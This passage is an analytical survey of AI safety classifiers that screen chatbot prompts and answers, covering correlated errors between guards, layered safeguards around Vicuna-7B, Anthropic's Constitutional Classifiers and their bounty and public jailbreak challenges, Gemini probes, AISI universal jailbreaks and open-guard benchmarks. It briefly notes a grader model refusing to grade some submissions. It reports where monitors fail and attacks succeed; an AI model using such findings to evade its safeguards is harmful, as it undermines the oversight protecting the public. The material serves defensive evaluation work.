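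A cascade that sent a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch counted a verdict as wrong when it differed from human ratings, and they suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Some of the shared errors may come from this gap in the criteria. Similarly, if an operator's policy omits a rule that its staff take for granted, a second model given the same policy would not correct the resulting errors.

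### Does a different family help?

Gorbett and colleagues studied the effect of model family most directly. They gave 15 open-weight models from five families claims such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", and used two kinds of linear probe to test whether each model treated the claim as true. One kind was based on the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other was fitted by logistic regression. They measured shared error as the proportion of false claims that both models in a pair treated as true.

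| Kind of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Shared error, same family | Shared error, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic regression | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models across families lowered the correlation with both probes but hardly changed shared error, which rose slightly with one of them. This was partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Leaving them out lowered shared error from 9.8% to 8.9% with one probe but left it at 8.4% with the other. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so family was a poor predictor of any one pair's result.

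The study tested judgements of factual claims, not harmful prompts. Its error rates were also high, around 17% to 21%, and at such rates many shared errors would occur even if the models erred independently. The formula shows that correlation matters more as models improve:

| Miss rates of the two models | Independent | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 4% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 10% and 5% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
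| 1% and 1% | 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.37% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a sixth of the joint misses when both models miss 20%, but more than a quarter when both miss 1%, because nearly all the joint misses of two very good models come from the correlation. Gorbett and colleagues' result may therefore understate how much an unrelated sidecar could add to a system that already misses little. The result is still a good reason not to accept a clearly weaker sidecar just because it comes from a different model family.

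Instead of estimating ρ, an operator can run both models on the same labelled harmful prompts and count the ones that both miss. The test set needs to be large, because with 1,000 prompts a difference between 22 and 29 joint misses could easily be chance.

Live traffic can't replace such a test, because a harmful prompt that both models miss looks like any other answered prompt. For factual claims, Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without labels. They showed each model a claim and its opposite, and if two models each accepted both statements, they shared at least one mistake. Most harmful prompts have no such opposite, so operators need labels for them.

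### Seven safeguards around one model

The formula assumes a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can rewrite a prompt after each refusal. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini applied the theory of redundant systems to security, where an opponent can look for weaknesses the parts share. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a chat model that is fairly easy to attack. The safeguards were a guard model, two linear probes, two filters for unusual wording, a cautionary system prompt, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt. The researchers used automated attacks to try to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

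Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that "failing together" can mean three different things:

| Meaning | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful request, with a separate prompt written against each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same requests past both safeguards? |
| Shared miss | The exact prompt | Do both safeguards miss it? |
| Failure of the whole system | Nothing | What does an attacker obtain when all the safeguards run together? |

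The joint-miss formula describes only prompts that both safeguards miss. Two safeguards could miss different prompts for the same request, in which case each would catch the prompt that the other missed.

Much of the safeguards' apparent shared vulnerability came from the difficulty of the requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When the same attack ran twice with no safeguard, the results correlated at 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.03, which was well within the measurement error. Accounting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation.

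To measure shared misses, the researchers ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, two other safeguards blocked only 7 and 30, and another two blocked none and left the model's answers unchanged. The errors of those last two had a correlation of exactly 1. This correlation doesn't measure how similar the two are, because each would also correlate perfectly with having no safeguard. Testers who measure the correlation between two screens should therefore also run the prompts without any screen, to check that each screen changes the results.

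The team then attacked several combinations of safeguards as working systems. The third column below gives the share of requests on which every safeguard in the combination had failed when each was attacked alone.

| Combination | Attack success rate | Predicted from separate attacks | Best safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
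| The two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |

Without the guard model, the combined systems did worse than predicted, and the two probes together were no better than the stronger probe alone. The same six safeguards around Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from separate tests. An operator who multiplies or overlaps results from separate tests will probably overestimate how well the combination works.

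The guard model provided most of the protection, but its effect varied by attack. One kind of attack succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards and 3% with the guard. Another succeeded 22% of the time without safeguards and 19% with the guard, even though it made only about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. An estimate of the joint miss rate therefore applies only to attacks like those in the test.

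Overlap is welcome when the errors are false alarms, because a harmless prompt that two safeguards both refuse is only one lost answer. If the harmless prompts that a related sidecar flags are mostly ones the primary would have refused anyway, the sidecar adds few lost answers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The expected number was 81 if their refusals had been independent. But the complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone. The researchers attribute these 23 refusals to interactions, since some safeguards change the text that the model or a later safeguard receives.

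These results all come from two older 7-billion-parameter models and 100 requests. The study didn't vary how the guard and the primary model were related, so it can't show whether a more closely related guard would have missed more.

### Combining a probe with a classifier

Two screens may share fewer mistakes when they read different inputs than when they come from different model families. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares three screens for Claude Sonnet 4: a linear probe on that model and two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. It tests them on about 7,000 exchanges from red teaming.

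The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also gave a lower attack success rate than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. The probe improved on the Haiku classifier more than the other external classifier did, even though it has the closest possible lineage to the primary model, since it uses the same weights, and the researchers trained it on the same kind of data as the external classifiers. The likely reason is that activations contain information that a separate model reading the text does not recover.

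The correlation compares how the screens rank all the exchanges by score, so it does not directly give the share of attacks that both would miss at a given threshold. The researchers also chose the weight for each screen using the same exchanges they tested the combinations on, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This probably made little difference for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

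In Gorbett and colleagues' study of factual claims, using probes on both sides did not make errors less correlated. Replacing two models' written verdicts with two probes reduced shared error from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. The correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written verdicts. The advantage in the Claude test therefore seems to come from mixing the two methods. An operator who can read the primary model's activations could pair a probe with a sidecar that reads the text, and might then choose the sidecar for its accuracy, even if it is closely related to the primary model.

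## Tests of classifiers built from the model they guard

Anthropic has run the most direct tests of guards related to the models they protect. It built several generations of classifiers from its Claude models, used them to guard other Claude models (and in one case the same model), and paid outsiders to attack the guarded systems. The classifiers were meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

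### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its own guard

In a study published in early 2025, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make an input classifier and an output classifier, then used both to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security faults. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The team estimates that the attackers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

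Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's design. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. A report earned up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got answered. The team graded answers by comparing them with those of a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer.

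None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, though nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. One report seemed at first to have beaten the system, but a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged the response.

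The test focused on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation that assumes a person completes a step 95% of the time with full details and 50% of the time with half the details. If the best participant got full details for 60% of the steps and half for the rest, the chance of completing a step would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps would then be about two in a million, compared with 7.7% with an unguarded model. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a real person could notice a mistake and ask again, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

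To find out which part of the system did the work, the team took a random tenth of the participants' queries and ran them against four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no safeguards | about 16% |
| Claude with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

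A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers to only 16% of the queries. This may be because the participants often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, and a question softened enough to pass may no longer have a dangerous answer.

The 16% is therefore the natural ceiling for these queries. Safety training lowered the success rate by only two percentage points, to 14%. The input classifier then stopped about six in seven of the attempts that would have got past Claude's own refusals. The remaining 2% is the joint miss rate of the primary model and the sidecar on these queries. Calculating the correlation between their errors would also require the share of harmful queries that the input classifier missed on its own, which these figures don't include.

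### Refusing 44% of traffic

The prototype that produced these results would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, a rate too high for any commercial chatbot. Hardly any of the traffic there concerns weapons of mass destruction, so nearly all of these refusals would have been false alarms.

This considerably weakens the result of the reward programme, because a screen that blocked every prompt would also have kept all 183 participants from their ten answers. The programme shows that a guard built from the primary model's own weights can withstand months of skilled attack when its threshold is extremely low, but not how the guard would do at a threshold users would tolerate.

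Sharma and colleagues later trained improved classifiers for the same policy, starting from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. These had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic and let through fewer of the recorded attacks than the prototype. However, the participants had written those attacks against the prototype, and nobody had yet been able to look for weaknesses in the new version. The team warns that the results may not be representative.

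### A smaller Claude as the guard

For a second set of tests, the team trained input and output classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to detect requests about chemical weapons, and used them to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the classifiers with thousands of software-generated jailbreaks, including kinds that were not in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

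The unguarded model failed far more often here (86%) than in the reward programme (16%) because the team kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This filter removed the softened questions that had lowered the earlier baseline. The drop from 86% to 4.4% is therefore a cleaner measure of what the classifiers add, but it comes from a fixed list of attacks that could not be adjusted to get past them.

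An output classifier can also flag an answer too late, after the user has already read something harmful. The team cut each blocked answer off at the token where the classifier flagged it and had a model judge the part the user would have seen. That part was harmful in 117 of 10,000 attacks (1.17%).

The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry. Among 1,000 chemistry-related queries from a public collection of chats, Claude refused 3.6% on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the refusals. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% on those from GPQA, a set of very hard science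 questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions while catching the same share of attacks, so the small guard's limited ability in chemistry probably causes some of these false alarms.

Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Almost all of this came from the input classifier, which screens prompts. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long, because it includes everything earlier in the conversation, while the average answer was about 600. Since the output classifier reads only the answers, the input classifier reads about 97% of the tokens the two process. Its share would be smaller for an operator whose users send short questions and receive long answers.

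### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded with the new technique. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

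So a system with a tolerable refusal rate was broken within a week, whereas the prototype that refused 44% of traffic had withstood a similar number of hours of attack over two months. The higher threshold for refusal probably contributed, but the comparison isn't exact. Participants in the public challenge could check their answers with an automatic grader as often as they liked, which a real attacker could not do, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have responded to attacks as they appeared.

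The grader was itself a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic found that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, so the effect on the contest was small.

### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year, compares four systems. Participants again tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

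| System | Guard built from | Model guarded | Serious failures / queries | Failures per million queries | Computation (separate screens = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens for prompt and answer | Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller internal model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
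| Two-stage cascade | A small internal model, then Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | The guarded model's activations and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computation column compares each system with the separate screens, not with the model being guarded. The last system needs 3.5% of the computation that the separate screens needed. Anthropic puts the computation it adds to Claude Opus 4 traffic at roughly 1%. The same guard would add a larger percentage to a primary model that takes less computation to run than Opus.

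The 13 failures of the separate screens included four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The people who found these four reported spending 27 hours on average. Such attacks often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on the hardest part of GPQA, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. An attacker may therefore get past the guard and still receive wrong instructions. Since the damage varied so much, the researchers expect that somebody could find an attack that does less damage.

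### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The separate input and output classifiers each screened only half of the exchange. An input classifier can miss prompts that look harmless without the answer, and an output classifier can miss answers that look harmless without the prompt. The reply "Yes, the second one, but use twice as much" could be about fertiliser or a poison, so it is hard to classify without the question.

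The exchange classifier, which also checks the prompt alone before the answer begins, needed no special training. The researchers gave their standard input classifier the answer to read as well. It had 2 serious failures in 226,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate screens, which had 13 in 695,000. The only jailbreak that answered all eight questions took 100 hours to find.

The failure counts are small. At the separate screens' failure rate, the exchange classifier would have had about four serious failures in 226,000 queries, and it would have had two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The evidence is stronger when all three systems that read the whole exchange are counted together. They had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the separate screens' rate.

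Part of the improvement may have come from using a larger model rather than from context, since larger classifiers caught more attacks in Sharma and colleagues' tests. In the older system, a model smaller than Haiku checked the answers. The exchange classifier used Haiku for this, which is also why it needed 50% more computation. The comparison did not include an exchange classifier of the smaller size, which would have separated the two effects.

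This result is discouraging for an operator who can only screen prompts, because a better sidecar cannot fully make up for not having the answer. An operator who can hold back the answer while it is being written can use the same trained model to screen both the prompt and the answer.

### How the cascade got cheaper

Computation fell from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4. Moving to a newer Haiku model with more efficient software cut it by a factor of three, and the two-stage cascade then cut it by a further factor of about 1.8. The cascade's first stage, a model about a third of the size of the second, checked every exchange and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Because it checked everything, it still accounted for 77% of the remaining computation.

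*Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the primary model. The researchers estimate that a probe on all layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe has to work while the answer is being written, although its training examples carry only one label for the whole exchange. This causes a problem, because a harmful exchange often starts with perfectly harmless sentences. If the training punished the probe for calling them harmless, it would learn to be suspicious of ordinary openings. The researchers made two changes:

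1. They averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer.
2. They weighted the training error at each token *t* by *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged logit and τ was set to 1.

With this weighting, a token with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The weighting therefore barely penalizes a low score on a harmless opening, even if the exchange later turns harmful, but it heavily penalizes a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, nearly as good as the Haiku classifier's, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

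In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two scores are then combined as

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, and a system with a threshold of 0 would let the exchange continue. Adding the classifier helps partly because its errors overlap less with the probe's errors than with another external classifier's.

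Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which the software records its verdicts without acting on them. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the classifier, and the two together flagged about 50, which would give a refusal rate of 0.05%. The probe can be set to flag exchanges readily because its alarm only sends an exchange to the classifier, which cleared about 99% of those it received.

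Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations under a chemical-weapons policy, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that a guard with a broader weapons policy flagged. Compared with the separate screens in the table, the final system's rate is about a third lower, at 0.050% instead of 0.073%. Two of the other systems refused slightly less than the final system, whose main advantage is that it needs less compute.

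Both figures also depend on the narrow policy. Very few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, and most conversations are about unrelated subjects. A guard that also had to screen requests about medicines, self-harm or fraud would encounter borderline cases far more often, and these tests don't show how many of them it would refuse.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, covers a harder subject, prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A security engineer testing a company's own network may ask almost the same question as a criminal. The study screened only prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared probes on that model's activations with three Gemini models given written instructions to classify the prompt. One of the three was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so in that case the sidecar and the primary model had the same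 weights.

| Screen | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly generated jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
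| The team's chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

Flash missed fewer attacks than the more capable Pro but flagged twice as many harmless security prompts. It probably just flagged prompts more readily, as a classifier with a lower threshold would, so the result is weak evidence that a model is the best guard for itself. The two can't be compared at the same false-alarm rate because both write only a verdict. Flash-Lite did worse than Flash on nearly everything, which fits the earlier evidence that a guard's ability matters.

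The probe did about as well as the larger models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It averaged its scores over short stretches of the prompt and used the highest average. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly changed the average over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

The team also built a cascade that passes prompts with a low probe score, blocks those with a high score, and sends only those in between to a Gemini model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The overall error weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

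Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. Anthropic and Google arrived separately at similar designs, in which a probe on the primary model screens all traffic and a related language model checks the doubtful cases. They report different levels of resistance to attack. The Google team acknowledges that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The difference may be due as much to the subject as to the classifiers, since the line between attack and defence is much less clear in computer security than in chemical weapons.

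### Lineage was never tested alone

All of these guards are related to the models they protect, and several work well. Neither company changed a guard's lineage while keeping everything else the same, so the results don't show whether the relationship is why these guards work well.

Two results from Sharma and colleagues come fairly close to testing whether a classifier works better when it is built from the model it guards. When they moved from classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the guard no longer had the same origin as the primary model, yet it resisted the recorded attacks at least as well and refused far less. If sharing the primary model's weights were a large advantage, the change should have caused some loss, but the team had also improved the training data and settings, which could have hidden it. They also compared three versions of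 Haiku as starting points, with the data and settings held fixed. The chat version had more in common with the guarded Claude model than the pre-trained version did, yet it made the worse classifier, so similarity of training seems not to have helped there, although all the candidates were Claude models.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also assumes that the identity of the guarded model makes little difference. Its separate screens guarded Sonnet 3.7 and its exchange classifier guarded Opus 4, but it treats the results as comparable because the classifier mostly determines how robust the whole system is. That assumption may well be right, but an operator choosing between a related and an unrelated guard would want to know whether it is.

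It would not be difficult to test whether a guard is weaker when it comes from the same model family as the chat model it protects. A team could train guards of equal size from Claude, Llama and Qwen base models on the same labelled prompts, then set each guard's threshold to the same false-alarm rate. People would then attack all nine pairings of a guard with a chat model from these families. If same-family pairs let more attacks through than mixed pairs, after allowing for how good each guard and each chat model is, shared lineage would be a weakness. Replaying recorded attacks would take less work, but it would miss what attackers could learn by probing a particular pair.

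### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic wrote the policies, trained the classifiers, chose the questions and built the grader for its own tests. The tests are still more credible than most, because the attackers were outsiders with a financial incentive and the company published its failures. However, the results of a reward programme depend on who takes part. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in the programme had found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

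The most important independent test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop, and AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary user who was flagged so often would probably lose access. AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. It also found the primary models' own refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers, which is consistent with Sharma and colleagues' comparison, where safety training contributed little.

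Similarly, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A safeguard that can be broken may still be useful if few people have the skill and patience to break it.

Other tests from 2026 cover whole products, so they can't show how much a classifier contributed. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared the safeguards of four models under the same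 conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while Grok 4.5's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's each broke for less than $300. The differences between companies are evidently large, but the companies differ in their models, training and monitoring as well as their classifiers.

A user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether it came from the model or from a screen in front of it, which makes the two difficult to separate from outside. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a safety index launched on December 1, separates refusals by the model from refusals by the service around it. If more testers did this, they could begin to measure, without the developer's help, what a screen adds.

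They need the developer's cooperation for anything deeper, and that has become less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice within a month.

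## How open guard models score outside their training conditions

Anyone can download an open guard model and test it without its maker's cooperation, so outside tests of open guards are much more common than those of Anthropic's or Google's classifiers. Most of these tests run every guard on the same list of labelled prompts and count the errors. They usually involve no primary model or attacker, which makes them easy to repeat, but each score depends heavily on the list.

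### GuardBench

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented GuardBench at a language-technology conference in November 2024. It combines 40 datasets, and a public leaderboard followed in 2025. The leaderboard covers more than 30,000 English prompts, as many again in each of German, French, Italian and Spanish, and more than 33,000 English prompts with answers. Guards receive an F1 score on each of these six sets. The overall score is the plain average, so prompts without answers make up five sixths of it. Some of the scores in October 2025 were:

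| Guard | Average | English prompts | Weakest other language, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 90.1 | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.5 | 90.4 | 83.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 84.8 | 88.0 | 83.1 |
| NVIDIA Aegis (Defensive) | 82.2 | 85.0 | 81.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.3 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| MD-Judge | 74.3 | 86.1 | 66.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.9 | 77.4 | 69.9 |

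Granite Guardian models took the first four places and six of the first ten. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the company trained them only on English data, and the project's leader credits their results in other languages to the underlying Granite model. That fits the idea that a guard inherits its base model's understanding, but all four languages are Western European, and most base models handle those well.

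The ranking is already dated. It has no scores for Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Current guards

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) is the newest large comparison, and it comes from a company that has its own guard. It tested 35 open guards on 44 datasets in September 2026. The table lists eight of them, ordered by their combined score. The last two columns give the share of prompt injections (text that tries to override the operator's instructions) that each guard caught.

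| Guard | Size | Aegis 2.0 prompts, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 | Injections caught, English | Injections caught, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason | 8B | 85 | 55 | 90% | 91% |
| SingGuard | 2B | 84 | 54 | 76% | 74% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6B | 82 | 51 | 88% | 99.9% |
| Shieldstral | 3B | 85 | 61 | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 86 | 58 | 83% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 85 | 55 | 73% | 89% |
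| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 76 | 30 | 71% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 71 | 26 | 66% | 53% |

The 99.9% figure is the least reliable one here, because at least 27% of the Russian injections overlap with HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data. Three of the 19 test groups behind the ranking also belong to the company that makes the guard, and without them the guard drops from third place to fifth.

Guards score low on ToxicChat partly because only about 7% of its prompts are toxic. Suppose a guard misses 10% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its F1 is 92. In 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, it would flag 63 of the 70 toxic ones and about 47 of the 930 harmless ones. Fewer than six in ten of its flags would be right, and its F1 would fall to 70. Harmful prompts are probably rarer still in most companies' traffic, so a guard's F1 there would be lower than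 its F1 on a balanced test set.

Llama Guard 4 is the largest guard in the table and has the lowest score in every column. It also did much worse than Qwen3Guard in two other tests. In *Exstill* (2026), its English F1 is 13 to 15 points below that of the paper's own 4-billion-parameter guard, which scores up to a point below the Qwen3Guard of the same size. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which covers 14 guards and 79,331 samples, reports that Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard caught 84% of the unsafe content, while larger guards such as Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75%.

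Some of Qwen3Guard's lead comes from flagging more readily. On a set of harmless prompts in *Exstill*, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8%, while two Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. A fair comparison would set every guard to the same false-alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) did this for Qwen3Guard and the older Llama Guard 3, and Qwen3Guard still caught more harmful requests. So flagging more readily doesn't explain the whole difference between the two families.

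### How the test setup changes the score

A guard's score can change by several points depending on how testers use it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, using whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each set. With strict mode on every set, the average is 86.2. An operator has to pick one mode before knowing which prompts will arrive, so 86.2 is closer to what a user of strict mode should expect. As *HaloGuard 2.0* notes, Mistral's comparison for Shieldstral averages the two modes, so its figures for Qwen3Guard differ from Qwen's.

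Some guards also need a policy from the tester. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison that Artificial Analysis made with NVIDIA, ran 7,232 prompts through current guards. The testers used the published templates for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard but wrote their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. Their ShieldGemma policy covers more than the four categories Google advertises, so the guard had to judge some kinds of harm it may not have been trained on.

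This may help explain why results for gpt-oss-safeguard conflict. It was among the guards that missed so much in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, but it caught more indirectly worded requests than any other guard in Karne's test, where it applied Llama Guard's policy. The two tests also used different prompts and different sizes of the model, so neither result shows how well the guard performs in general.

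A guard may also have an advantage on its own developer's test. In *PGuard*, PolyGuard-Qwen has the highest score on the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language test from the same project. *HaloGuard 2.0* used failures on that benchmark to generate corrective training data. Its guard then scored 83.1 on the benchmark's answers, five points above the best rival, but the rivals had not been trained on such data.

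### New prompts

Testing guards on newly written prompts can show whether they have merely learned the public tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap between the two sets, at 6.5 percentage points.

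The public set had about 500 harmless prompts and the new set had only ten, so a guard that rarely flags anything would score much higher on the public set even if it had been trained on neither. This difference explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop. Even assuming it judged every harmless public prompt correctly, it flagged at least 85% of the harmful public prompts, compared with at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

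Young suggests that the guards had seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also be harder, since many present a harmful request as research or business. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts written in the same style as the public ones.

Two guards, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and an NVIDIA model, sometimes wrote harmful content instead of a verdict. A sidecar's output normally goes to software and not to the user, but that software has to treat a reply without a label as unsafe, or the prompt will pass the screen.

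A high score on a fixed list of prompts, even a new one, is weak evidence that a guard model will stop an attacker who can keep changing a prompt until it gets through.

### Harmful requests in mild language

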